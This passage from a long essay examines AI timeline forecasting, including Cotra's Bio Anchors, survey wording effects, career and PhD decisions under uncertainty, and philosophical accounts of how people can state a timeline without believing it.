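Before METR had measured any time horizons, forecasters relied on a different trend, the growth of computing power. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*. She started with a figure for the human brain's computation, estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network that performs as much as the brain, and lowered that estimate over time to allow for better algorithms. She assumed transformative AI would arrive when someone could afford the training, and her median was about 2050.

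Others had used the brain as a yardstick before Cotra, with very different results. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. Tom Davidson later extended Cotra's approach and got 2040, but his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms. The AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good record, particularly as used by Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg. This is generous to Moravec, because his two dates are thirty years apart.

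Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, asks why Cotra's report had such good premises but still produced a date that now looks about twenty years too late. One answer is that she got a single parameter wrong, the speed at which algorithms improve. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years. Halving it every two and a half years cuts the requirement 16-fold in a decade, while halving it every year cuts it about 1,000-fold.

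In a discussion of the report, a reader suggested that social pressure might have set the date, so that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the answer sounded respectable again. The reader meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not deception. In 2022 she moved her median earlier, to 2040, as opinion around her was also shifting earlier. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than events. The reader counted about five changes behind the new date, none of which simply raised the speed of algorithmic progress. So in 2020 she could have reached an earlier date without using a higher figure for algorithms.

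A defender of the report replied that only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote it, so she had little choice of figure. She openly rounded the figure down, and rounding it up would still have given a date far too late. The defender added that anyone can make this accusation against any forecast, and nobody can fully disprove it.

The wrong parameter is the better explanation because there is direct evidence for it. The five changes show that Cotra could have adjusted the date, but not that she did so to please anyone. Still, the suspicion is reasonable, and it applies equally to forecasters whose friends expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo cut his required horizon when coding agents were impressing nearly everyone he knew. Forecasters could protect themselves by writing down each input and the reason for it before the program calculates a date.

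### Answers that depend on the question

Most AI researchers who answer surveys about timelines have no forecasting model, and their answers show how unstable unaided intuition can be. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every possible task was 2047, but the median date for when all occupations could be automated was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so an AI that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job. The question covered only whether automation would be possible, not whether anyone would want it.

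The form of the question also made a large difference to the forecasts. The organisers asked some researchers how likely a milestone was by a certain year, and others in which year it would reach a certain probability. Someone with a definite distribution in mind who named 2045 as the year when the chance reaches 50% would also put the chance by 2045 at 50%. The AI Futures Project takes the difference between the two sets of forecasts as a sign that most of the experts hadn't thought much about when AGI would arrive, which seems right. A person who defers to "the researchers' median" is therefore relying partly on how the survey question was worded.

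People who think a lot about timelines can have similar trouble. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update, who had a detailed opinion, first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. When he looked at his numbers more carefully, he found he was close to Lifland on both milestones he checked, and he remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

### When to trust a forecaster's intuition

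The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts such as firefighters, whose intuition is often good. In 2009 they published a joint paper on when to trust intuition. They agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who predict politics decades ahead meet neither, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor sign that an intuition is right.

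Predicting what the next coding model will be able to do comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Progress has been reasonably regular, companies release new models every few months, and a forecaster who uses them for work soon finds out where they fail. But there have been only a few dozen important releases to learn from, while a chess master has seen many thousands of positions.

Forecasters get some feedback on their intuitions about the trend's future slope, and that feedback led Kokotajlo to revise his doubling time within about three months. But the feedback may be getting worse. METR already can't measure the best models precisely, and longer tasks cost much more to build and to time. In December, Kokotajlo worried that METR might have almost given up on measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady growth from the start of a much faster rise.

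Nobody has had practice at judging either the horizon an Automated Coder needs or the size of the final adjustment, because no company has ever automated all its coding. Lifland felt that his earlier decision to move the date later had been right, but he was comparing it with a newer forecast, since the event hadn't happened.

Kokotajlo has a better reason to trust his intuition. He relied on it almost entirely when he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 description of the following five years, and he thinks the forecast held up well. Unlike Lifland, he was comparing his intuition with real events. The result is good evidence that Kokotajlo has a feel for how AI develops over a few years, though he is grading himself, and the forecast might be little known today if it had gone badly. It's weaker evidence that he can tell whether a one-year horizon is enough.

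### Is a guess better than a blank?

A forecast still depends on an input that the forecaster refuses to guess. Someone who draws a straight line because there's no data on whether doublings will get easier has assumed that they won't. A forecaster who won't name a required horizon can't turn the trend into a date, and will probably fall back on a general impression, which contains the same guesses but hides them from scrutiny.

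Once a guess is written down, other people can change it. *The practical value of flawed models* describes doing this with the *AI 2027* code, by setting the chance of the faster-than-exponential curve to about zero because it looked suspicious. In his reply to titotal, Lifland said that readers who were sure there was no such effect, but accepted the rest of the model, should still give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The curve strongly affected the forecast, but removing it didn't make the early date absurd.

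An equation can make a guess look like a finding. One Effective Altruism Forum user cited the economist Paul Samuelson, who repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. The user thought a bad model could be worse than no model, even if it came from a prestigious source and nobody had a better one. titotal had seen people base life decisions on the *AI 2027* model, and advised them instead to look for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI.

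titotal's advice is sound for anyone who can follow it, but some choices can't be made equally good for every date. A student who has to accept or decline a five-year PhD this month needs some probability that AI will transform his field before he finishes, even a rough one. He can use the calculation from METR's 16 hours as long as he keeps its guesses attached. "September 2028, if a one-year horizon is enough and doublings keep taking four months" gives his adviser two specific things to question. If the adviser thinks real research needs a three-year horizon and expects doublings to slow to seven months, the date becomes May 2031, and they can argue about those two inputs.

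## How do career advisers and the people they advise use timelines?

A student who asks whether to start a PhD often gets a timeline along with the advice. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit, has advised people for about fifteen years on how to do good with their careers. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because its staff thought it "plausible" that AI companies would build AGI by 2030. The argument holds even if AGI by 2030 is unlikely, as long as the chance is large enough to matter given such high stakes. But a reader could easily think that 80,000 Hours had forecast AGI by 2030.

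The staff also suggested that readers check whether they were acting in line with their own best-guess timelines. One commenter replied that short timelines don't make other work less urgent. The commenter wrote that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now.

### What Todd worked out and what he was told

In an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded in May, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd said he focuses on when AI will be able to do AI research by itself. Each company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, and he cites an estimate that five years of progress might fit into one year.

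Todd took his most striking numbers from other people. In the transcript from 80,000 Hours, he says he visited the San Francisco Bay Area in February and was "pretty shocked" by what he heard. Many of the people whose forecasting records he most respected gave a 10% chance of reaching this milestone in 2026. He also cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave 60% by the end of 2028, and says he has heard similar views from staff at DeepMind and OpenAI. He doesn't explain how either figure was derived.

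Todd does make some arguments that a listener can check. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to around $10 billion, and he thinks that extending this growth for three more years implies something like AGI in three or four years. Revenue would then reach $10 trillion, about a third of the US economy. By that point, either AI would be doing an enormous amount of work or the growth would have slowed, and one can't tell which from revenue figures.

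Todd also argues that AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. The number of human AI researchers has grown by 30% to 40% a year, while the efficiency of algorithms has tripled each year, so each doubling of researchers has come with three or four doublings of efficiency. This assumes the researchers produced all the gains, though they also had more computing power for experiments every year. He accepts that chips would still be scarce and that growth in computing power may slow.

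Todd's two kinds of evidence overlap, because he says company staff "just draw the trendlines forward a few years", which is also what he does with revenue. Their agreement with him is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although they know better than he does how much their tools help them.

Qureshi's summary of the interview attributed both the 10% and the 60% to "some leading AI researchers", but Todd had taken the 10% from people he considered good forecasters and the 60% from Clark. Someone who repeats the figures after reading only the summary will be deferring to a group that may never have stated both.

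### Which scenario to plan for

Todd describes three scenarios. In the fastest, the companies' predictions are right, AI can do AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030. In a slower one, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay AI that can do AI research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, possibly for decades. He leaves listeners to decide how likely each one is.

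Todd advises most young people to plan for somewhat later dates. A new student can do little about AGI in 2029, he argues, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or 100 times as able to help as a recent graduate. He advises established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, to concentrate on early dates. Others think everyone should act as if the fastest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it.

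He describes the best year to aim for as the point where a person's growing ability crosses the falling value of helping, though strictly it is the point where ability grows at the same rate as the value of help falls. If the value of help falls by 10% a year, someone who becomes 30% more useful each year should keep preparing until their growth slows to about 10%.

By late 2026 the advice had become more urgent. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a cross-post from the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez addresses people who already think superintelligence might be a year or two away. She used to say "Yeah, maybe" when such people asked her whether to switch to AI safety. Now she tells them to do it, because 2027 could be the last year most people can make a difference, though she admits they may have longer.

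Rodriguez cites a growing number of experts, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Earlier in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now suggests that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months. He reasons by analogy with AI's effect on mathematics, so listeners can at least ask whether AI research is similar to mathematics. Todd said in May that most people shouldn't act as if only the next three years mattered. A twenty-year-old who heard both Rodriguez and Todd would have to decide whether the news since May outweighs the case for preparing.

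### A sprint or a slow investment

A first-year university student tried in 2026 to turn a timeline into a plan. One option was a sprint, which meant studying machine learning full-time and contributing to AI safety as soon as possible. The other was to stay at university and build foundations. The student guessed how much good each would do, in arbitrary units of impact:

| | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
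|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Slow investment | 0 | 50 |

If short and medium timelines are equally likely, the sprint is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 units and the slow investment 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25. If p is the probability of short timelines, the sprint wins when:

5p + 2(1 − p) > 50(1 − p)

That requires p to be above 48/53, or about 91%. The student thought it would be worrying to be that confident about such an uncertain question, and concluded that slow investment was better.

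The student said the numbers were made up, and the result depends mostly on the 50. If it were 10, the threshold for sprinting would be 8/13, or about 62%. Someone who is 80% confident in short timelines should invest slowly if the payoff is 50 (10 units against 4.4) but sprint if it is 10 (2 units against 4.4). Finding out which payoff is closer to the truth could help them choose more than months spent refining the 80%.

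Todd's comparison with a senior official seems to support the figure of 50, which is 25 times what the sprint yields on medium timelines, but it describes someone who succeeded. Most people who join a government never become very influential. If one in five gets the full 50 and the others get 2, the average is 11.6 and the threshold falls to about 66%. The student could improve on this guess by asking people ten years into such careers how many of their classmates got as far as they did.

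### Does a PhD depend on the date?

In early 2023 an adviser at 80,000 Hours argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) that people considering a PhD worry too much about timelines. The argument used a Metaculus forecast with a median AGI date of July 2027. Forecasters gave a 9% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, had already arrived, and a 41% chance that it wouldn't arrive until after January 2029, six years away. If all work becomes worthless once AGI exists, a six-year delay leaves a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay is still worth it if it makes the person a little more than twice as effective.

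The same reasoning works for any timeline. If q is the chance that AI arrives during the PhD, the PhD has to multiply the person's later impact by 1/(1 − q):

| Chance that AI arrives first | Improvement needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Lawsen's conclusion holds up well in the first two rows. A student who moves from 20% to 50% needs a bigger benefit from the PhD, but a good supervisor or a talent for research could easily provide it. The conclusion fails for the people Rodriguez is addressing. Someone who puts 90% on superintelligence within five years would need the PhD to make them ten times as effective, and few PhDs do that.

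Lawsen also thinks a PhD is more than a delay, because doctoral students do research, some of it valuable, and people who skip the PhD usually spend a couple of years learning the basics anyway. Some careers require the degree, so skipping it means choosing a different career. But academics have less access to the most advanced models than company researchers do, which matters more if AGI is close. He also thinks it's a mistake to start a PhD without checking whether you could already get the job you want.

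One commenter thought the urgency had been understated, because the number of people working on AI safety was growing by perhaps 40% a year and each extra person would matter less later. The commenter estimated that a year of work in 2023 could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of work a decade later, which corresponds to average growth of about 12% to 26% a year. Research also happens in steps, so 100 people can't do in one year what 10 people can do in ten.

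Lawsen replied that some effects go the other way. As AGI gets close, people will know more about what it looks like, and experienced researchers become more valuable as juniors join the field and need supervision. It's also easier to leave a PhD than to get into one later, so a student can start and then quit if timelines shorten. The commenter accepted that work could become more valuable closer to AGI. Neither had measured these effects, and the commenter's range alone is wide enough to change the decision.

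Another commenter wrote that shorter timelines should mean fewer PhDs overall, even if personal fit matters most to each student. That seems right, since a PhD that was barely worth doing with a 20% chance of short timelines isn't worth doing when the chance is 50%.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord argues that because experts disagree, most people should have a broad distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, and should plan for all of it. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines. When Ord wrote in 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A person who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

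Ord thinks governments should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but that people in AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. Books are his main example. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, and he now regards it as one of the best things he has done. A new book would take about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI by then at about one in five. The risk of being too late therefore lowers the book's expected value by about a fifth. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, after allowing for timelines.

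If AI arrives in 2035 or later, different companies may lead the field and different politicians will be in power. Ord therefore advises people who plan for late dates to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now, and to avoid saying things that would discredit them if AI came late.

A commenter doubted that people were preparing well enough for early dates either. The commenter had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) if timelines were short.

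### Do short timelines deserve extra weight?

The commenter mentioned earlier who tries to state probabilities without deference agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. His other reason was that he thought work aimed at early dates had more leverage, meaning it does more good if those dates turn out to be right.

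He gave several reasons. Few people are working on the problem now, and it's easier to plan for a world that resembles the present. Early arrival is also more dangerous, so work on it can reduce more risk. He added that people think more clearly about concrete, nearby problems, and that work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI comes late, more so than the reverse.

Will MacAskill, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and his co-author Taylor aren't convinced that work aimed at short timelines does more good. Their *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They accept that early arrival is riskier and more neglected, but argue that a later date leaves time to recruit people, raise money and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25%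 a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large.

MacAskill and Taylor also ask how good the future would be if humans avoided an AI takeover. They estimate that it would be 30% to 50% better on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, partly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. At the top of that range, someone would do more good on the 2027 timeline only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by more than 1.5 times as much as on the 2035 timeline. They think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage this, while funders probably can't, because it's hard to spend billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they favour timelines of more than ten years.

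These figures come from a rough research note, and some depend on contestable assumptions. The authors rate the 2045 timeline lower mainly because they expect authoritarian countries, especially China, to have more influence by then. A LessWrong reader asked why anyone should expect the US to lose its lead. Still, the authors' distinction between researchers and funders is useful to advisers, because "short timelines have more leverage" may be good advice for one client and bad advice for another.

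### When will people make the important decisions?

One forum writer proposes asking when people will make the most important decisions, instead of when AI will reach some level. Governments and companies have probably made some of these decisions already, and will make others after AI passes the usual milestones. People who treat the median forecast as a deadline ignore what comes after it.

The writer's example is someone considering a two-year master's in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make the person 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, and would make no difference after that. With a median timeline of late 2033, the person can work for seven years without the degree or five years at 1.4 times the effect, and the total effect is the same.

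The writer, who mostly defers to Ryan Greenblatt on timelines, then uses Greenblatt's estimates of when the important decisions will happen: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Skipping the degree gives 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points up to 2036. Taking it gives nothing before 2029 and 1.4 × 45 = 63 points from 2029 to 2036, so the master's comes out slightly ahead.

Next, the writer assumes that, compared with work in 2029–2036, work before 2029 has three times the leverage and work after 2036 has a third. On the same scale, skipping the degree then scores 3 × 15 + 45 = 90 points, and the master's scores clearly lower, at 63.

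The date didn't change between the last two calculations, only the leverage. The result flips once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of later work, because 1.2 × 15 + 45 = 63. The writer got the 3 by "crudely repurposing" answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and admits it could be badly wrong. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that the true figure is always above 1. So the proposal improves on a single median, but anyone who uses it has to borrow or guess a second set of numbers, and in this example they decide the answer. (The writer is on a four-year leave from a master's and probably won't go back.)

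Another AI policy writer argued in 2026 that impact no longer builds steadily over a career. Most of it may come in a few short crises, as it did for pandemic experts in March 2020, and nobody can predict when these will happen. The writer therefore advises staying flexible and close to the people who will be making decisions. This advice doesn't depend on a precise date, but the writer still says that a six-year PhD before doing anything useful "seems insane". The writer has seen several people become leading experts on a narrow policy topic within a year, which is encouraging, but a beginner can't tell from these cases how many others tried and failed.

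### What people do with a borrowed date

Nobody seems to have counted how many people have changed their plans because of someone else's timeline, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines* (April 2025), she describes people who abandon projects that might peak in 2029 because they think work only counts if it is finished before the median date. They then spend months looking for a faster project, which turns out to be worse.

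Suppose a project would produce 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second, and so on up to 5 in its fifth. If AI makes it pointless after three years, it will still have produced 6 units. Someone who drops it at the start, searches for six months and finds a project that produces 2 units a year will have produced only 5 in the same three years, even though the early date was right.

In a later comment, Elmore said she was thinking partly of people at PauseAI who wanted to replace protests with attempts to go viral online. She also said several people who came to her for career advice had told her a PhD was obviously ruled out. She disagreed, because a PhD student has a flexible job and a campus full of people to organise, as she had found at Harvard. These are her own observations, and she has an interest in keeping people at protests, but the mistake she describes is real.

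In another anecdote, the LessWrong critic says funders turned down work on human intelligence enhancement because timelines were short. The critic thinks the work is valuable, and funders sometimes give a polite reason instead of their main one. If timelines were the main reason, the funders treated them as ruling the work out, when they only lower its expected value. On Kokotajlo's distribution, a project that needs until 2037 to pay off keeps about 24% of its value, so it would have to be about four times as good as the alternatives. That may be a reason to reject it, but the funder has to compare the projects first.

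Press reports from August 2025 describe students who left university because of AI. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* retells a Forbes article about Alice Blair, who started at MIT in 2023 and feared she "might not be alive to graduate". She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had helped run its AI safety club, told Forbes that AGI was maybe four years away and that each year of college was a year lost from a short career. Gary Marcus said AGI within five years was extremely unlikely.

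Fakty's *Страх перед стремительным развитием ИИ заставляет студентов в США бросать учебу* (2025), a Russian-language account of the same Forbes article, adds that Blair took a leave of absence but doesn't plan to return. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, and his brother, roommate and girlfriend left for similar reasons and now work at OpenAI. All five students come from one article, and four of them knew each other. Kaufman also said the work was interesting and his colleagues were the smartest people he had met, so he might have left even with a later timeline.

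Public figures give similar advice to much larger audiences. Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team and has a PhD in AI, says in Financial Express' *'Law and Med school are no longer safe'* that AI "is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD". He appears to mean that others will have solved the field's problems by then. He also warns that medical and law students may be throwing away years of their lives. He gives no argument for the date, so a student who follows his advice is deferring to his job title.

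Figures for students in general mostly reflect worries about jobs, which a student can have without any view on when AGI will arrive. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of the 2025–26 academic year, in which computer science and computer programming both lost over a tenth of their enrolment, while healthcare and engineering gained about 3% on average. The Los Angeles Times' *College students are in search of 'AI-proof' majors* (2026) cites a 2025 poll in which about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects.

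The newspaper found that advisers, professors and parents had no answers for these students. Josephine Timperman, a 20-year-old at Miami University in Ohio, switched from business analytics to marketing because she thought AI could easily automate the basic skills she was learning. She kept analytics as a minor and plans a one-year master's in it. If she is wrong about AI, she will have lost much less than someone who left university.

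## How can someone state a timeline without holding it?

Alice Blair left MIT because she feared she might not live to graduate. Other people state dates just as early and change very little. Whether they believe those dates depends on what belief is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually define it as, roughly, taking something to be the case. A person can hold a belief without keeping it in mind. But that definition doesn't settle what someone believes when they state one year and plan for another.

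Suppose a university researcher works on AI safety. When people ask for her timeline, she says "2030", meaning a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all of her work by the end of that year. She is also founding a research centre that she expects to do its best work in 2060. She could do this and still believe her date, because a median of 2030 leaves half the probability for later years, and Toby Ord would say that some long projects are worth starting for the sake of those years. But she has budgeted for human analysts in 2050 and written nothing about what the centre will do if AI can replace them, so her plan isn't a hedge against AI arriving late.

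### Does she believe 2030?

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that the strength of a belief is how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected strength of feeling as a measure, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. In his example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks she knows the right road but sees someone across the fields who could tell her, and the distance she would walk to ask shows how unsure she is.

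The researcher has a similar choice. She could spend two months redesigning the centre's first projects so that they finish before 2030. She estimates that this would save ten months of wasted work if AI arrives by then, and nothing if it doesn't. If p is her probability that AI arrives by 2030, the redesign is worth doing when:

10p > 2

At 50%, she would give up two months to save five on average. If she still refuses, she is acting as if p is below 20%. On Ramsey's account, she doesn't believe 2030 to the degree she claims, and the most time she would give up for the redesign shows how strongly she does believe it. This works only if she has described her aims correctly. She might enjoy the original projects, or think that a few wasted months won't matter once AI has transformed the world, and then she could refuse even at 50%. The same difficulty arises when we infer beliefs from how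 people bet or save money.

In his 1992 book, *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes belief, a passive feeling, from acceptance, an active policy. By his definition, quoted in *Mind and Supermind*, accepting a claim means making it one of your premises for "deciding what to do or think in a particular context". A juror may believe the defendant is guilty but accept that he is innocent, because the prosecution hasn't proved its case.

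Either of the researcher's dates could be one she has accepted for work without believing it. If her team has agreed to design safety tests as if AI will arrive in 2030, she may say "2030" at work while expecting 2050. Or perhaps a funder demanded a thirty-year plan, and she accepted 2060 for the application while believing 2030. Her words and her plan would be the same in both cases. To find out which date she believes, you'd have to see which one she uses when no project calls for either, such as when her nephew asks whether to train as a translator.

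Soter proposes in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that when people seem to have moral or practical reasons to believe something despite the evidence, these are really reasons to accept it. People discussing timelines can easily confuse reasons to accept a date with reasons to believe it. Being unprepared for AI in 2030 could be disastrous, which is a good reason to plan for 2030 but no evidence that AI will arrive then.

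The researcher could also believe the 2030 date while her automatic reactions don't yet reflect it. Visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway high above the canyon floor, believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but some still cling to the side. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) calls their automatic reaction an alief, a linked set of impressions, feelings and impulses that can conflict with what a person believes. Gendler once travelled to a meeting without her wallet and had to borrow cash from a friend. While telling him she had no wallet, she was searching her bag for it to put the cash away.

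The researcher might similarly give a talk on AI replacing scientists by 2030, then ask a first-year student where he hopes to be a professor in 2045. On Gendler's account, she can believe her 2030 date and still alieve that the future will look like the present.

But an alief can't explain the researcher's thirty-year budget for the centre. Gendler judges what people believe by what they endorse, how they would bet, what they infer and how they behave overall. Drawing up the budget took a long series of inferences, and the researcher had months to notice that they didn't fit her date. If a colleague points this out and she immediately starts rewriting the plan, she probably believed her 2030 date and had failed to apply it. If she leaves the plan alone and can't say why, it's hard to explain that as an automatic reaction.

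Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Belief in Belief" suggests a less flattering explanation. He retells Carl Sagan's story of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it's invisible, and when they offer to throw flour into the air to show its outline, he says flour passes through it. He has an excuse ready before anyone runs a test, so he must expect the garage to look empty. Yudkowsky uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "belief in belief" for this, meaning that the man believes he ought to believe in the dragon and mistakes this for believing in it.

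Someone could ask the researcher what she expects to see by the end of 2028 if her 2030 date is right. If she explains in advance why AI may look unimpressive that year and why this wouldn't count against her date, she probably expects an ordinary 2028. She may say 2030 because she thinks serious safety researchers believe it and she wants to be one. In that case she isn't lying, but she doesn't believe the date. Some excuses for a slow 2028 are reasonable, because progress could be slow until AI automates AI research and then speed up suddenly. But if she believes her date, she should still be able to name some result that would make it later.

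### When neither yes nor no is right

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2010) argues that if someone sincerely judges one thing but tends to act as if the opposite were true, it's not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't. He treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes the ice is thin will say so, but will also skate carefully, imagine falling in and warn other skaters. A person can have some of these dispositions without the others.

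The researcher argues with colleagues who say 2050 and feels uneasy whenever a company releases a better model, but she has also budgeted for those analysts. A conference organiser who needs someone to defend early dates can fairly say she believes the 2030 date, but a student who wants a supervisor with a sense of urgency would be better off hearing that she doesn't. A more careful answer describes what she does in each situation. On this account, no single observation could settle whether she believes the date, though she would come closer to believing it if it started to affect her hiring, her budget and what surprised her.

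Schwitzgebel had already suggested in *In Between* (2001) that probabilities don't describe such states well. The researcher might act as if the chance of AI by 2030 were 50% when she chooses which papers to write, but 5% when she plans the centre. The redesign calculation would reveal only the second figure.

Schwitzgebel allows for excuses. A skater who doesn't warn the others about thin ice because the sun keeps him from seeing them still believes the ice is thin. A funder's demand for a thirty-year plan would similarly excuse the researcher. But if she had an excuse for every choice that the 2030 date didn't affect, it would not be useful to say that she believes the date.

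Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, thinks a person's actual confidence can change with the setting. The researcher might be at 50% on stage and 10% in a budget meeting, and sincere both times. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves no way to describe what a person believes overall, for instance while mowing the lawn. This matters for timelines because anyone who wants to defer to her needs one distribution and would have two.

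Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argues that Schwitzgebel's examples fall into several categories that need different explanations. That seems right for timelines, since the researcher can't work out what to change from learning only that she is in between believing and not believing her date. Still, a demanding standard of belief has some merit. Schwitzgebel defends one in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, partly because it encourages people to examine themselves. If sincerely saying "2030" were enough to count as believing it, the researcher would have no reason to check her budget against that date.

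### Five causes, and which of them are faults

The researcher may be lying. She says "2030" because early dates attract funding, but would tell a close friend "2050". The lie is hard to detect from her plans, because an honest person's plans could also fail to match her stated date for other reasons.

Someone who states a timeline may be repeating what her group thinks. If everyone in her department says 2030, she may say it too, without having worked through the reasons or changed what she expects to happen. She isn't trying to deceive anyone and may not have noticed that she has no forecast of her own. Her mistake is leaving out the source, since she could accurately have said, "People here mostly say 2030."

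Someone can state a timeline as a working assumption without believing it. There is nothing wrong with this if they call it an assumption, since the date misleads people only if they take it for a forecast. Gendler sets her watch five minutes fast, and she hurries when she looks at it even though she knows the real time. Similarly, a team might plan for 2030 because finishing too late would be much worse than finishing too early.

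She may also believe her 2030 date in the abstract without connecting it to her everyday expectations. Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month and realises that he needs another route. He still drives towards the bridge the next two mornings. He also asks his wife to collect the dry cleaning, forgetting that his new route goes past the shop. Similarly, the researcher may never have considered what her date means for an analyst she hires in 2029, an oversight that one good question might fix.

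People who live ordinary lives are often not contradicting the short timelines they state. In the forum thread *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, CyrilB (2025) asked whether people were living as if AI might soon kill them and everyone they loved. One person took short timelines into account when deciding how to help others, but otherwise needed to "preserve my own sanity" and live day to day. A university teacher thought the risk was high but didn't know when it would come. He loved his family and his job, and felt there was nothing more he had to do before he died. He also thought he had a good chance of surviving because his parents own four houses in a Swedish forest. A third person expected AI to take another 5 to 20 years to displace most workers even after it could do nearly all remote jobs, so "99% business as usual" seemed good enough for most people.

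Only the first of these people was setting a belief aside, and they did so deliberately. The teacher was already living the life he wanted, and the third person was calm because of what they expected. Someone who saw only their calendars might wrongly conclude that none of them took AI seriously.

The last cause is weakness of will. The researcher expects AI by 2030 and thinks she should shrink the centre, but keeps putting it off because she dreads telling her donors. Her delay doesn't make her forecast wrong, just as a smoker who can't quit may still be right about what cigarettes do to people. Ramsey's method fails here, because someone using it would infer from her inaction that she expects AI later than she really does. If she readily admits that she ought to change the plan and can say what is stopping her, a listener has no reason to think she expects a later date.

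Whether the gap matters therefore depends on who is asking. Someone who wants to use her forecast needs to know what she expects and why. Her donors and staff also need to know whether she'll act on it.

### Stating a later date than you hold

A person can also state a later date than they believe. Suppose another researcher expects AI by 2030 and has turned down every project that would finish after then. A parliamentary committee asks for his timeline, and he says "probably the 2040s" because he fears its members would stop listening if he said 2030. That is as insincere as exaggerating, although it sounds more responsible. He could avoid saying anything false by telling them AI "could well arrive within a few decades", but they would probably still infer a later date than the one he believes.

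If several witnesses do this, they also create false agreement. Suppose five witnesses hold medians of 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2050. If the three with the earliest dates each add ten years, the committee hears 2040, 2042, 2045, 2040 and 2050. The middle answer moves from 2035 to 2042, and the range halves from twenty years to ten. The committee would think that the experts agree more than they do, and that none of them expects AI before 2040.

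Some forecasters have openly stated dates that differ from their intuitions or from their all-things-considered views. Daniel Kokotajlo's model gave a later date for the Automated Coder than his own hunch did, and he held the later date because he trusted the model more. A commenter on *Broad timelines* leaves deference out of his numbers and says so.

If social pressure led Ajeya Cotra to keep the date she gave in 2020 late enough to sound respectable, as some suspect, it changed what she believed, so she still held the date she stated. To show that someone gave a later date than they believed, you'd need evidence of the earlier date, such as a private message from the same month.

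### Hearing a date and changing little else

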